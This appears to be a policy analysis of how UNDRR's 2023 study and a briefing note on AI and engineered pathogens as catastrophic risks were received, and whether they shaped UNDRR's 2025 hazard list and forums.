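In the note, Stauffer and colleagues describe AI mainly as something that makes other hazards worse. AI systems that advise military commanders might intensify a dispute between nuclear powers, and a health agency that relied on AI might miss a new outbreak. People could also misuse AI to design a deadlier pathogen. Stauffer and colleagues then go further and call AI "an existential risk in and of itself", citing the Simon Institute's study, so the note does not independently confirm the study's argument. Their citation lists Stauffer as the study's lead author, which UNDRR's catalogue page does not, so it helps settle who wrote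 the study.

Publicity for the note gives a misleading impression of the survey by emphasizing AI. The summary on the International Science Council's page for the report by Stauffer and colleagues identifies climate change and AI as key factors but mentions none of the ten hazards that respondents scored.

Biotechnology, the study's other subject, appears in the scored list only as part of a larger category. Stauffer and colleagues discuss engineered pathogens under deadly pandemics, alongside natural ones. They write that engineered pandemics are thought less likely but may be more dangerous, because someone could design a pathogen to spread faster or resist vaccines. For this comparison they cite a model of the probability of nuclear war, presumably because of a numbering mistake. Natural and engineered pandemics share one entry, so a respondent who feared only a new influenza and one who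 feared only a laboratory-made virus would both have answered yes. The survey therefore doesn't measure how worried specialists were about synthetic biology.

### Ten characteristics and ten challenges

Stauffer and colleagues wanted to use the list to find out what escalating hazards have in common, so that governments could prepare for dangers nobody has thought of yet. For example, a food reserve would help if either a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war spoiled several harvests, and the people who stocked it would not need to know in advance which was coming.

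They identify ten characteristics and pair each with a weakness in government and a past disaster that illustrates it.

| Characteristic of the hazard | Challenge for governments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grows exponentially and spreads itself | Inadequate preparedness | Ebola in West Africa, 2014–2016 |
| Reaches the whole world | Limited geographical reach | COVID-19 |
| Sets off severe, rapid effects in many systems | Ineffective coordination | Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 |
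| Changes societies and economies irreversibly | Systemic rigidity | Financial crisis, 2007–2008 |
| Exceeds the capacity to respond and recover | Overwhelmed capacities | Hurricane Katrina, 2005 |
| Erodes trust and cooperation | Fragile cooperation | Cold War |
| Is uncertain and complex | Managing uncertainty | Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010 |
| Needs several governments to act | Shared responsibility | European migrant crisis, 2015–2016 |
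| Originates in technology | Pace mismatch | H5N1 influenza research, 2011 |
| Is new and results from development | Lack of anticipation | Chernobyl nuclear accident, 1986 |

The pairing of technological origins with pace mismatch comes closest to the 2023 study's argument about slow governance. Stauffer and colleagues add that officials may lack the expertise to judge work that crosses several scientific fields. In 2011, two research groups independently altered the H5N1 bird flu virus to pass more easily between mammals than the natural strain. Such a virus could start a pandemic if it escaped or if someone copied the method to do harm. Scientists, policymakers and biosecurity experts then argued fiercely about how to weigh the benefits of the research against this danger.

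The altered viruses already existed by the time of that argument. A regulator could still limit publication or tighten laboratory security, but it was too late to decide whether anyone should make the viruses. A funder or safety committee would have had to ask about transmissibility before the work began, as in the kind of review Seifert and colleagues proposed two months after the note came out. The case is good evidence that oversight can come late. It is weaker evidence that technology moves faster than regulation, because Stauffer and colleagues do not establish whether the authorities lacked suitable rules or failed to apply the ones they had. New rules would help only if suitable ones were missing.

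The H5N1 research was at most a near miss, but Hurricane Katrina killed more than 1,200 people. Stauffer and colleagues use Katrina to show what happens when a hazard exceeds the capacity to respond. Governments build hospitals, rescue services and communications to handle events up to a certain severity. A worse storm within that limit means more work for rescuers, but beyond it the services themselves begin to fail. Telephones stop working, ambulances cannot get through, and people die of injuries that a hospital would normally treat. During Katrina, local, state and federal authorities were all unable to cope, which the note attributes to poor preparation and communication and a shortage of resources.

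Katrina is only partly comparable to a global catastrophe. It left most of the United States undamaged and able to send help, while a nuclear winter would leave every country short of food at once. A toll of 800 million deaths would also be more than 600,000 times Katrina's. A government that doubled the number of rescue boats in New Orleans would be better prepared for the next hurricane, but hardly any better prepared for a worldwide famine.

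Katrina also shows a flaw in how Stauffer and colleagues arrived at their characteristics. Hurricanes are not among the ten hazards with escalation potential, yet Katrina clearly exceeded the capacity to respond. To show that a characteristic distinguishes the most dangerous hazards, the team needed to show that it is rarer among the other 292, but they did not make that comparison. The ten hazards also do not all share every characteristic. A volcanic eruption does not originate in technology, as the note concedes in general terms, and it does not spread itself as a virus does. Three of the ten characteristics are illustrated with climate change or AI, neither of which respondents had scored. The characteristics are best used as a checklist for examining a national emergency plan, because they are untested as a way of predicting which hazard will escalate.

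A "circuit breaker" is an action that slows or stops a disaster while it is still growing, such as when an electricity grid operator disconnects a failing region to keep the power on elsewhere. Stauffer and colleagues recommend looking for equivalents for other hazards and adding them to existing contingency plans, with regular tests. Such plans would be useful even if the survey had picked the wrong ten hazards.

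### Who should be in charge

Stauffer and colleagues conclude that central parts of government should probably deal with global catastrophic and existential risks, so that these do not add to the burden on disaster management authorities. They give the scale of the risks as their reason. In a severe pandemic, a government has to make decisions about borders, schools, factories, the army and public borrowing within days. A prime minister can give orders to the ministries concerned, but the head of a disaster agency usually cannot. Stauffer and colleagues also consider it essential to negotiate with other countries and with large companies, which central government is in a better position to do.

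Sundaram and Mani partly support this view. They found that governments and international bodies mostly manage catastrophic risks one hazard at a time, and that responsibility for the vulnerabilities that let a hazard spread is even less clear. They think it is almost impossible to say with certainty who would be responsible for managing a global catastrophe, because there is no precedent. An office at the centre of government could at least assign these responsibilities before a disaster.

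Such an office would have weaknesses. Its staff would answer to politicians who face elections, and a new leader may not share a predecessor's interest in a hazard such as volcanoes. Disaster agencies, by contrast, have staff who have run evacuations and know which mayors they can reach at night. In a small island state, the same few officials might do the work whichever office was responsible. The note acknowledges that countries differ greatly in capacity and calls for help for those with less, but it does not propose a budget or say which central office should lead.

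Stauffer and colleagues also want governments and other responsible organisations to build measures against escalation into all their disaster risk reduction, even though much of that work would fall to the authorities they hoped to spare. The two recommendations are compatible if the centre of government decides which catastrophes to plan for and pays for the planning, while disaster agencies contribute their experience of exercises and emergency operations. That would resemble the arrangement Cass-Beggs had suggested in New York, in which disaster officials would speak up about AI without having to regulate it.

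UNDRR was not in a strong position to bring this about, because most of the ministers at the New York meeting came from outside the central departments it would now have to persuade.

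## How disaster risk practitioners and researchers responded

Disaster specialists discussed the two publications at three online events in 2023, outside the UN's formal meetings. Stauffer presented the study at a workshop in May, and UNDRR held two sessions on the briefing note in November. The records list who spoke at each event but include very little about what the audience thought of the argument about extinction.

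### The workshop in May

According to IRDR, the research programme that ran the workshop, 365 people registered and 108 attended, from 52 countries. The workshop opened discussion of a research priority called "Harness technologies, data and knowledge for risk reduction", so most speakers came to discuss technology as a tool. IRDR scheduled five presentations, two shorter responses and 15 minutes of questions in an hour and a half.

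Xianhong Hu of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, came closest to Stauffer's subject. Hu listed four ethical problems with generative AI: human oversight, accountability, data privacy, and whether anyone can see how a system reached its answer. A regulator could work on all four without taking a view on extinction. Li Pan, from an international engineering federation, spoke after Stauffer and acknowledged that generative AI had caused "concern and fears". But Li Pan thought that provably safe AI was possible and that people should face the new era with confidence. These remarks came nearest to opposing Stauffer's view, though IRDR does not present them as a reply.

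The other speakers discussed more immediate concerns. Bapon Fakhruddin of the Green Climate Fund said disaster agencies were behind other industries in handling data. Shiling Xu, who lectures at a Red Cross academy in China, wanted tools to make sense of the fragmentary and contradictory reports that arrive during an emergency. Pradip Khatiwada described an information system in Nepal that helps local and national officials share data on disasters.

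In the discussion, participants exchanged news of data platforms and asked how technology could improve early warning. IRDR's summary contains no question about existential risk, but seven speakers shared 15 minutes, so time may have run out. Qunli Han, IRDR's director, closed the workshop by calling on governments and scientists to make the most of new technology while guarding its "lines and boundaries", so that it serves the public good. This call was compatible with either accepting or rejecting Stauffer's worst case.

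### The Global Risk Dialogue

UNDRR gave the briefing note far more time. The first session of its Global Risk Dialogue, on 13 November, covered research, and the second covered governance. UNDRR had announced the second session for 20 November, but the German Committee for Disaster Reduction gave the date as 28 November when it passed on UNDRR's invitation, so UNDRR probably postponed it.

The two sessions had 11 listed speakers. Six came from organisations that had published the note, and three of those six, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and Anne-Sophie Stevance of the International Science Council, had helped write it. A seventh, Barbara Carby, had given feedback on it. Of the speakers, she had the most experience of running a disaster agency, having headed Jamaica's and founded the one in the Cayman Islands. The other four were Fabrice Renaud, who studies environmental risk at the University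 of Glasgow; Sumaya Nur Adan, a scholar at Cambridge; Shanna McClain, who manages NASA's disasters programme; and Matthew Lim, the health attaché at the United States mission in Geneva. Lim was the only diplomat, and his taking part did not commit his government to anything.

UNDRR's description of the governance session said that the event would "call for risk policymakers to specifically address gaps" in how they deal with hazards that could set off a global catastrophe. UNDRR had promised a similar call to researchers in the first session. It had therefore decided what the sessions would recommend before anyone spoke. This is normal for a launch event, but it makes the recommendations poor evidence that the audience agreed. UNDRR posted recordings of both sessions, but the event pages have no written conclusions.

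### Who has cited the publications

At least three later publications cite the study or the note, all produced by UNDRR or its partners. Two practitioner networks advertised the Dialogue but did not comment on the note.

| Publication | What it did | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| UNDRR's midterm review report, 2023 | Referred to the study several times, according to the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | UNDRR had requested the study |
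| Briefing note by Stauffer and colleagues, 2023 | Cited the study on AI | Stauffer wrote both |
| Review by Sundaram and Mani, 2025 | Quoted the note on the need to understand extreme risks | Both reviewers co-wrote the note |
| German Committee for Disaster Reduction, 2023 | Advertised the second session | None apparent |
| EU civil protection network, 2023 | Passed on UNDRR's notice of both sessions | None apparent |

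The count of independent citations is therefore zero so far, but this is a minimum, because a civil protection agency may use a UN document in an internal paper that no search would find. Neither the lack of citations nor the quiet audience in May shows whether specialists accepted or rejected the argument, since most of them may never have read either text.

RAND's national risk assessment for the United States covers much the same hazards as the briefing note. Congress ordered it in 2022, before UNDRR had published either document, so it shows that a government wanted this kind of analysis but not that UNDRR influenced the decision.

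New Zealand is a better test because its government published a draft briefing on the country's long-term resilience to hazards in August 2025, almost two years after the briefing note. According to Wilson, Kerr and Boyd's *New government document on hazards*, the draft covers earthquakes, tsunamis, local volcanoes, severe weather and solar storms, but neglects global catastrophic risks, including those from AI. The briefing note also mentions solar storms, but the volcanic eruptions it covers are much larger and could happen anywhere in the world.

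In *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance*, the New Zealanders Boyd and Wilson want the government to add nuclear war, large eruptions overseas and bioengineered pandemics. Stauffer and colleagues recommended something similar, but the similarity should not be credited to their influence, because Boyd and Wilson had already urged international policymakers to take existential risk seriously in a 2020 article, three years before the note. Boyd's consultancy, Adapt Research (2026), complained in a report on a conference in Alicante that risk science still gives too little weight to unlikely catastrophes that cross borders. If that is right, the two UNDRR publications had not changed the field much in three years.

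No detailed independent critique of either publication is known. The main objections come from remarks at UN meetings, UNDRR's own priorities and general criticism of existential risk studies.

### Budgets that frequent disasters already exhaust

A disaster agency that can't pay for this year's floods has an obvious reason to ignore a catastrophe that may never happen. UNDRR's publications support this reasoning. For the COP28 climate conference in late 2023, UNDRR repeated its forecast of 1.5 disasters a day by 2030. In its 2023 annual report, it called helping towns and cities a "critical priority" because most disasters are small and local.

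Stauffer and colleagues reply that governments should build measures against escalation into all their disaster planning, which would improve planning for "risks of any scale". Sundaram and Mani likewise argue that preparing for the largest disasters helps societies cope with smaller and more frequent ones. Stauffer and colleagues also reject the idea that catastrophic risks belong to the distant future, since the threat of nuclear war has existed for more than 75 years.

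This is true of a hospital generator or an emergency radio network. But a sensible government would buy those for ordinary storms anyway, so the possibility of extinction adds little to the case for them. That possibility matters more for measures that an ordinary disaster would never justify, such as a way to grow food without sunlight. The reply is weaker for these measures because the minister has to find new money for them.

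Some preparation for rare catastrophes costs little more than staff time. Sundaram and Mani describe how NASA and FEMA, the American disaster agency, have rehearsed an asteroid impact in five tabletop exercises. An international asteroid warning network and a group of space agencies now share the work of finding dangerous objects and planning responses. Astronomers discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 in late 2024 and then put its chance of hitting the Earth at more than 1 per cent, enough to activate the network. Its members informed governments and arranged more observations, which had ruled out an impact by April 2025.

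The asteroid 2024 YR4 was large enough to destroy a city, but it did not threaten civilisation. Asteroids are also unusually easy to rehearse for because astronomers can calculate their orbits, whereas nobody can give a disaster agency four months' notice of an engineered virus. Still, the case shows that officials can agree in advance who will alert whom, and at what level of danger, without taking much from the flood budget.

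### A small field in rich countries

Existential risk studies began with philosophers and scientists at a few wealthy universities, and officials in countries such as Bangladesh or Mozambique may reasonably ask why the UN should adopt the field's list of dangers. Sundaram and Mani's review, which UNDRR and the International Science Council commissioned, supports this concern. It found that a majority of publications came from the United States and Britain and a very small share from Africa. South America accounted for 3.4 per cent, southern and Southeast Asia for 3.6 per cent, and European countries other than Britain for 38.8 per cent. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent, presumably because one paper can have authors in several regions.

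The reviewers call their analysis crude. They searched only English-language academic literature, although much of the field's work circulates outside journals. They also write that no institution in Asia or Africa focuses explicitly on these risks, but their appendix lists centres at Kyoto University and Peking University among those mainly dedicated to them. The imbalance is surely real, but its exact size is uncertain.

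In *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research* (2024), Jehn, Engler and colleagues grouped the field's papers by how much their reference lists overlapped. They found ten clusters, including AI, pandemics, climate change and transhumanism (the idea that people should use technology to exceed present human limits). One cluster covers risk management, but none is named after disaster risk reduction. Sundaram co-wrote the paper, so it isn't fully independent of the review.

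The review's public version is dated May 2025, 20 months after the note it was meant to inform, so practitioners at the 2023 Dialogue could not consult this version when they considered where the note's ideas came from. Sundaram and Mani have put it in Cambridge's online repository under a licence that lets anyone reuse it with attribution.

Cremer and Kemp (2021) make a more fundamental criticism in *Democratising Risk*. They wrote two years before the UNDRR publications, about existential risk studies in general rather than the agency, but they noted that the field's ideas had reached reports by the UN Secretary-General. They criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism with the ethical views that the best future contains the most total wellbeing and that effects on the far future should often decide what people do now. Few people hold all three beliefs,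 they argue, so a field built on them shouldn't decide which dangers matter for everyone.

Cremer and Kemp also point to who funds the field. By December 2021, they report, the foundation Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, not all of them existential. The technology millionaire Jaan Tallinn co-founded CSER, which later helped publish the briefing note. Kemp worked at CSER, so the criticism came from inside one of UNDRR's partners.

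Part of this criticism does not apply to the note, because Stauffer and colleagues leave lost potential out of their definition. Cremer and Kemp explain that, under Bostrom's definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe even if people lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years but made no major technological progress. People can object to extinction or collapse without holding transhumanist views.

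The complaint about who does the defining is harder to answer. The note by Stauffer and colleagues had seven authors, all working for organisations that it lists in Switzerland, France or Britain. But its three reviewers included the disaster risk specialists Omar-Darío Cardona, from Colombia, and Shuaib Lwasa, from Uganda, and another 21 people, including Carby, commented on the methods or content. Reviewers, however, mostly improve a document whose subject someone else has chosen. UNDRR could have started by asking disaster officials in 20 poorer countries which events they thought their societies would not survive, then compared the answers with the academic list.

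Where researchers live matters more for the remedy than for whether their argument is right. A virus engineered in Boston would kill people in Lagos regardless of who first wrote about it, but countries that already have a technology view restrictions on it differently from those that don't. Rios Rojas had told the Bali meeting that poorer countries should join the discussion early for this reason.

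### Fear and the security services

In New York, Mishra worried that talk of AI destroying the world would frighten governments away from a useful technology. Some evidence suggests that the public can hear about catastrophes without panicking. Kerr, Boyd and Wilson (2025) report in *Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks* that most New Zealanders they surveyed wanted their government to plan for such risks. But people can support a plan because they are frightened, and Mishra was talking about policymakers in a country with far greater development needs than New Zealand. The survey weakens the case for staying silent to avoid public panic, but it doesn't address his concern about losing the technology's benefits.

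The word "existential" may cause alarm or confusion. *The existential risk space of climate change*, an academic article that isn't about UNDRR, describes several competing uses of the word, including those of catastrophic risk researchers, the climate movement and people writing about COVID-19. An island's president who calls rising seas an existential threat usually means that the country may disappear. An official used to that meaning could easily misunderstand a study about the end of humanity, or think that its authors were belittling the island's problem.

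Cremer and Kemp warn of a different danger, which scholars call securitisation. Once officials treat a subject as a matter of survival, they may claim exceptional powers or secrecy that the public would otherwise refuse. A health ministry that finds a strange virus, for example, would normally share its genetic sequence with foreign laboratories. If the intelligence services took charge because the virus might be a weapon, they might classify the sequence, and other countries would lose weeks of work on a vaccine.

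Sundaram and Mani recount how Russia used the Biological Weapons Convention's procedures in 2022 to accuse Ukraine and the United States of breaking the treaty. The formal meeting of the treaty's parties reached no consensus, and the Security Council rejected Russia's proposal for an investigation, largely because the evidence was lacking. If a disaster agency starts to discuss engineered pandemics, governments could make the same accusations in its meetings.

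The best reply is that a civilian disaster agency is a safer place for the subject than a defence ministry. UNDRR works through published guidance and open meetings, and most of what Stauffer and colleagues recommend is ordinary civilian work, such as strengthening health care, making contingency plans and setting standards for AI. However, their recommendation that central government take the lead on the worst risks does increase the danger, because in many countries it would put the work close to national security staff. A government could reduce the problem by requiring the central office to publish its plans and leaving health data with the health ministry.

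### Expertise in AI and biology

Most disaster managers know how to run a coastal evacuation but not how to assess an AI model or a gene sequence. Hiring enough specialists would be expensive, and AI companies would often offer them higher pay than a disaster agency could.

Disaster agencies may not need to hire many experts of their own. FEMA turned to RAND for its assessment of catastrophic risk and relies on NASA for the astronomy in its asteroid exercises. In both cases, FEMA contributes its knowledge of emergencies and others provide the science. An agency still needs a few people who can tell when outside experts are exaggerating, especially in a field this small, where the available experts often know one another and share funders.

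The UN already has a non-binding framework of this kind for deliberate releases of disease. Sundaram and Mani report that the UN's disarmament office drew it up to set out what each organisation would do in an attack. More than a dozen bodies helped to develop it or joined the discussions, including the World Health Organization, Interpol and the UN's humanitarian coordination office. Sundaram and Mani do not list UNDRR among them. To join the group, UNDRR would have to show what it could add. Its most plausible contribution is helping countries prepare before an attack, for example by helping them write plans and find out whether their hospitals could carry them out.

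For AI, the division of labour is less settled. Sundaram and Mani cite a 2023 survey that sorted proposals for international AI institutions into seven types, from bodies that build scientific consensus to bodies that enforce limits. Disaster managers have little to contribute to most of these, but one type would stabilise a crisis and organise the emergency response. If a faulty AI system shut down a country's electricity, engineers would have to find the fault. Others would have to move patients out of hospitals and get water to people in tower blocks, which disaster managers already know how to do.

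## What changed in UNDRR's work after 2023

A publication can influence an organisation a little or a lot. Four tests, each harder to pass than the one before, help to judge what the 2023 study and the briefing note achieved inside UNDRR:

1. Later publications cite them.
2. UNDRR commissions more work on the subject.
3. UNDRR changes an official tool that governments use.
4. UNDRR changes its budget, its staffing or what it asks governments to do.

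Work also has to be new to count as a change. UNDRR updates its tools every few years, so an update released after the study may have been in preparation long before it.

### Citations and further work

The study passes the first test, although the known citations come from UNDRR and from Stauffer's own team.

The result of the second test is less clear. UNDRR later published the briefing note, commissioned a literature review for it and held the two sessions of the Global Risk Dialogue. But work on the note had begun before the study came out, so the study's reception cannot have prompted it. Both publications probably came from an interest among UNDRR staff that was already visible in Bali.

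UNDRR's flagship series covered a different subject that year. The *2023 Global assessment report on disaster risk reduction* (2023), a 51-page special edition, came out between the study and the note. In its summary, UNDRR warns that a growing number of disasters is endangering economic and development gains, and names global warming as the main cause. UNDRR released the edition at the UN's annual forum on sustainable development, which largely determined its subject, so the choice is weak evidence of how seriously UNDRR's staff took the study.

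The list of hazards is a better test, because governments use it and because UNDRR revised it soon after publishing the note.

### What the hazard list is for

UNDRR and the International Science Council (ISC) keep the Hazard Information Profiles so that people in different countries mean the same thing by "flash flood" or "chemical leak". Their *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025) describes who uses them. The World Health Organization and the International Organization for Migration have built the profiles into their own reference systems. UNDRR uses the profiles' hazard names in the Sendai Framework monitor, where governments report their progress, and in a separate system that tracks disaster losses. In the Maldives, officials matched local words for hazards to the profiles' terms, then used the results to review which hazards mattered most. That review informed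 the country's disaster strategy for 2024–2030.

Leaving a hazard off the list therefore affects how disasters are recorded. If a faulty AI system blacked out a city, the official recording the losses could choose "power outage", but there is no code for AI. Ten years later, nobody could search the database for disasters that AI had caused or tell a minister whether the problem was growing.

An entry would be less useful for existential risk, since nobody would be left to record losses after an extinction. It would help by making smaller AI failures visible while governments could still learn from them.

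### How a hazard gets onto the list

In the 2025 edition, UNDRR and ISC restate the rules that shaped the original list, including those that require measurable limits in space and time and exclude underlying drivers of risk.

A new process began in August 2023, when a steering group with members from 18 UN bodies, scientific networks and other institutions started work. Eight technical teams, one for each type of hazard, drafted the changes and sent them to outside reviewers. The steering group then approved the results. A separate group of users met every month from July 2024 to May 2025, partly to point out missing or redundant hazards. Anyone who wanted AI on the list therefore had somewhere to propose it, but UNDRR and ISC do not record whether anyone did.

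The teams' membership made some proposals more likely than others. The technological team's eight members came from the Green Climate Fund, the UN Environment Programme, the World Health Organization, the engineering company RINA and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology. All nine members of the biological team worked for the World Health Organization or the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The members of these two teams were well placed to advise on dam failures and cholera, but none came from a company that builds advanced AI or an institute that tests it.

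The chemical team explained its choices in more detail than most teams, and paid particular attention to the scale and frequency of past events. It gave ammonium nitrate, the chemical that exploded in Beirut's port in 2020, its own entry because of the number and size of such explosions. It dropped phosphine, a toxic gas, because phosphine incidents tend to be much smaller. This is a reasonable way to rank chemicals, but it excludes any unprecedented catastrophe. The full list is less strict, since it includes meteorite impacts, which have no comparable record of deaths in modern times.

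### What the 2025 edition contains

UNDRR and ISC released the new edition on 4 June 2025. UNDRR's *Hazard definition and classification review* (2025) gives the final count of hazards as 281, down from 302. UNDRR's announcement, *From heatwaves to cyber threats* (2025), put the number at 282.

Most of the fall came from merging overlapping entries. The teams also added about 20, including space debris, tunnel failure, marine heatwaves, Marburg virus and rain. PreventionWeb, a website that UNDRR runs, lists all 281 by name in its *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* (2025). None of the names refers to AI, synthetic biology or engineered pathogens.

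The closest entries to AI are the seven on cyber hazards, which the technological team reorganised. It kept malware, data breaches and cyberbullying. It replaced the other five entries with four new ones:

- advanced persistent threats, in which skilled intruders stay hidden in a network for a long time;
- denial of service, in which attackers overload a website or system until it stops working;
- supply chain attacks, in which they tamper with software that other organisations rely on;
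- social engineering, in which they trick people into giving them access.

People could use AI for any of these. A chatbot can write a convincing fake message from a hospital's finance director, and an AI system that writes code can help build malware. The new entries therefore cover some AI misuse, in that an official would know where to record the result.

The new cyber entries cover accidents less well than the old ones. The old entries included "misconfiguration of software and hardware" and "outage", either of which could have described an AI system that failed without being attacked. Going by the titles, the new group is mostly about deliberate harm. UNDRR's abstract of the 2023 study had put unintended effects and accidents ahead of misuse, so here the list has moved slightly away from the study's concerns. An official could still record the consequences of an AI accident under entries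 such as power outage or critical infrastructure failure.

The revision also affected the ten hazards that scored highest in the briefing note's survey.

| Hazard in the briefing note | Closest entry in the 2025 list |
|---|---|
| Volcanic gases and aerosols | Unchanged |
| Deadly pandemics | Several, including pandemic influenza and COVID-19 |
| Antimicrobial resistance | One entry in place of two |
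| Harmful algal blooms | Unchanged |
| Nuclear agents and nuclear winter | Nuclear agents |
| Radiation agents | Radioactive agents and material |
| Infrastructure disruption | Critical infrastructure failure |
| Internet of things hazards | No entry of its own |
| International armed conflict | Unchanged |
| Environmental degradation from conflict | Unchanged |

The technological team removed the entry on connected devices less than two years after the note came out. That may have been right, since the note's case for that hazard was so weak. But a team using the survey as a guide would probably have kept the entry, or at least explained the removal.

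### Why AI has no entry of its own

The list's rules would make AI difficult to include, however dangerous someone thought it was. Unlike a flood, which has a place and a date, AI is used in banks, armies and hospitals at the same time, so it lacks the measurable limits that the rules require. The rules also exclude drivers of risk, and Stauffer and colleagues had described AI as one, alongside climate change. The absence of an entry is therefore poor evidence that the experts considered AI and thought it harmless.

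A narrower entry, such as the failure of an AI system that runs an electricity grid, would meet the rules more easily because it has a time, a place and known countermeasures such as manual controls. But the 2025 revision made narrow entries harder to justify too. The first edition had separate entries for tsunamis caused by earthquakes, volcanoes and underwater landslides. The teams merged them because, for someone using the list, a tsunami has the same characteristics and effects whatever caused it. By the same reasoning, a blackout caused by AI would not need a separate entry from blackouts with other causes.

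This works well for disaster responders, because a family on the tenth floor needs water whether an ice storm or faulty software cut the power. It works less well for prevention, which was the study's main concern, because burying the cables would protect a city from ice but not from faulty software. The teams dealt with this problem for tsunamis by describing the possible triggers within the single entry. They could do the same for AI in the entries on power cuts, water supplies and telecommunications.

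The new edition has a section where such information might go. Each profile now has a diagram showing which hazards can trigger the profiled hazard and which it can trigger. But the diagrams identify hazards by their numbers on the list, so AI and climate change can't appear in them because neither has a number.

The diagrams also leave out amplification, in which one hazard makes another more likely or more severe. UNDRR and ISC mention such links elsewhere in a profile where information is available, and recommend more work on them. Amplification is the relationship that matters most for the briefing note's account of AI and the one on which the note had most to contribute, but it is the least developed part of the 2025 format.

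An entry could still be added later. The new numbering system leaves room in each group, so another cyber hazard could be added after the seventh. The teams also created umbrella entries, which give general information about a family of hazards without profiling every member. The one on toxic gases covers gases that have no entry of their own. An umbrella entry on failures of automated systems could similarly cover grids, hospitals and air traffic control. UNDRR and ISC recommend examining some categories more deeply in future reviews to identify "emerging hazards", which would give someone a reason to propose such an entry.

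### Engineered pathogens

The study's other subject already fit the list better, and the revision changed little about that. An entry called "biological agents" is in both editions. In the table that matches old entries to new ones, its name includes CBRNE, which stands for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive. Emergency planners use this label for dangerous materials that someone might release on purpose, so an attack with an engineered virus would probably belong under this entry.

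The list also includes smallpox, which the world eradicated more than 40 years ago. The disease could come back from laboratory stocks or from a virus rebuilt with synthetic DNA. A health ministry that plans for every disease on the list would therefore have to consider something close to the study's biological scenario, perhaps without connecting it to new technology.

The merging rule is weaker for pathogens than for tsunamis because, as Stauffer and colleagues had noted, an engineered virus might not behave like a natural one. A plan based on past influenza pandemics could then fail because of the virus's origin. This is a fair argument for describing engineered pathogens separately, whether or not they could cause extinction.

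### Whether the briefing note influenced the revision

In 2020, the experts who drew up the first list recommended regular reviews. The steering group began work in August 2023, a month before UNDRR published the note, so the note probably did not start the revision.

The most important addition, the section on how hazards interact, also has an earlier origin; the 2020 recommendations also included work on cascading and complex hazards. In 2023 the partners surveyed 154 people about the profiles, and respondents asked for more on how hazards interact. They also wanted pictures, plainer language, more precise information for emergencies and better links with software. In a presentation, ISC (2025) later gave similar reasons for the update, along with new scientific knowledge and the need to make some groups of hazards more "future proofed", but did not mention catastrophic risk.

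The 2025 edition credits neither publication. Its reference list does include another briefing note, on systemic risk, which ISC and UNDRR helped to produce in 2022, so the editors were willing to cite papers of that sort. The long list of contributors includes no one from the Simon Institute.

Jenty Kirsch-Wood of UNDRR and Anne-Sophie Stevance of ISC, who co-wrote the briefing note, did help to run the revision, however, as leads in the steering group chaired by Virginia Murray. Comments on the survey's results had come in that March, so both must have known them when the work began. They may have raised AI in a meeting and lost the argument, or they may equally have decided that a dictionary of hazards was the wrong place for it, which would be defensible since they had just called AI a driver.

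Either way, the people in charge of the list knew the argument about AI as well as anyone at UNDRR, so ignorance can't explain why they published an edition without it. On the third test, the study and the note had no traceable effect in the documents.

### The Global Platform of 2025

UNDRR and ISC released the new list during the eighth Global Platform in Geneva in June 2025. Rios Rojas and Stauffer had raised technological risk at the same forum three years earlier. More than 3,600 people from 177 countries attended the 2025 meeting, and about a tenth of them described themselves as part of the science and technology community (Gill, 2026, *Rejuvenating and strengthening the science–policy interface required to implement the Sendai Framework*).

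UNDRR has a global advisory group of about 20 scientists, whose job is to tell its head about recent trends, challenges and opportunities. Joel Gill, an earth scientist at Cardiff University, argues that the group had little collective influence. He saw no sign of it in Geneva, and when he wrote his article, the group's online membership list dated from 2017–2018.

A second body, the Scientific and Technological Community Major Group, is supposed to speak for scientists in UN meetings. ISC and the World Federation of Engineering Organisations coordinate it. Gill found that they made no statement at the Platform, posted none online, and had not openly consulted the wider community beforehand. He suggests this may be because they have limited resources and two other large UN meetings took place around the same time.

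Civil society groups were much more successful. A global network of them came to the meeting with agreed messages, and the co-chairs included some of these in their summary, the *Geneva Call for Disaster Risk Reduction*. Its predecessor, the *Bali Agenda for Resilience*, had mentioned "frontier risks" without defining them. Organisation apparently matters as much as evidence in getting a phrase into such a document. An institute that wanted the next one to mention AI might achieve more by persuading a few dozen grassroots groups than by writing another study.

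Gill's evidence is limited because he was one observer at a large meeting and judged several of the bodies partly by their websites, which he admits may not show everything they do. He had also advised on the hazard list, so he was not a complete outsider. But his account helps explain why an idea could appear in UNDRR's publications in 2023 and then have no regular route to governments. The advisory group would have been an obvious place to discuss whether AI belonged on the disaster agenda.

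He proposes three reforms. Scientific unions would appoint contacts to pass members' views to the Major Group and report back. Journals and conferences would turn their findings into short reports for policymakers. UNDRR would hold a regular meeting on science and technology before the Global Platform, with a written outcome for governments to discuss.

The third would probably help the study's supporters most. UNDRR held a three-day science conference in 2016, which Gill considers pivotal in getting researchers involved. A similar meeting could spend a morning on AI instead of a few minutes in a plenary.

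The first reform might work against them. Gill suggests a cheap version in which the International Union of Geological Sciences asks its members for their top priorities in a newsletter. Geologists would probably name earthquakes and landslides. AI researchers mostly belong to other organisations, and few people in any of them work on extinction. The study reached UNDRR through personal contacts and a direct request, the kind of informal route Gill wants to make less important. A more open process would be fairer to a seismologist in Nairobi but could make it harder for a minority concern to be considered.

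### AI as a tool for disaster agencies

UNDRR and its partners have paid much more attention to what AI can do for them. UN DESA's summary of the Secretary-General's 2025 report to the General Assembly on the Sendai Framework (A/80/333) lists AI, satellite-based maps and disaster tracking platforms as new tools that are improving early detection and decisions. UN DESA adds that the use of emerging technologies must become standard practice. The dangers it describes are climate change, pollution and biodiversity loss, which the UN calls the triple planetary crisis. The full report may mention risks of AI that the summary leaves out, but they would not have been one of its main messages.

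The same emphasis appears in IRDR's *Accelerating the Implementation of the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction* (2026), a draft from the research programme that hosted Stauffer's talk in May 2023. Under the research priority that his workshop addressed, the draft recommends using AI to predict disasters and analyse risks as they develop. It also calls for research on "emerging risks, and extreme hazards", which is broad enough to include the study's subject.

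Elsewhere in the draft, IRDR proposes research on how misinformation and denial affect the way societies manage risk. Stauffer had made a similar point about shared knowledge, but IRDR places the topic under inequality and vulnerability rather than technology. Part of his argument had become a topic of ordinary disaster research, though there is no sign that his talk was the reason.

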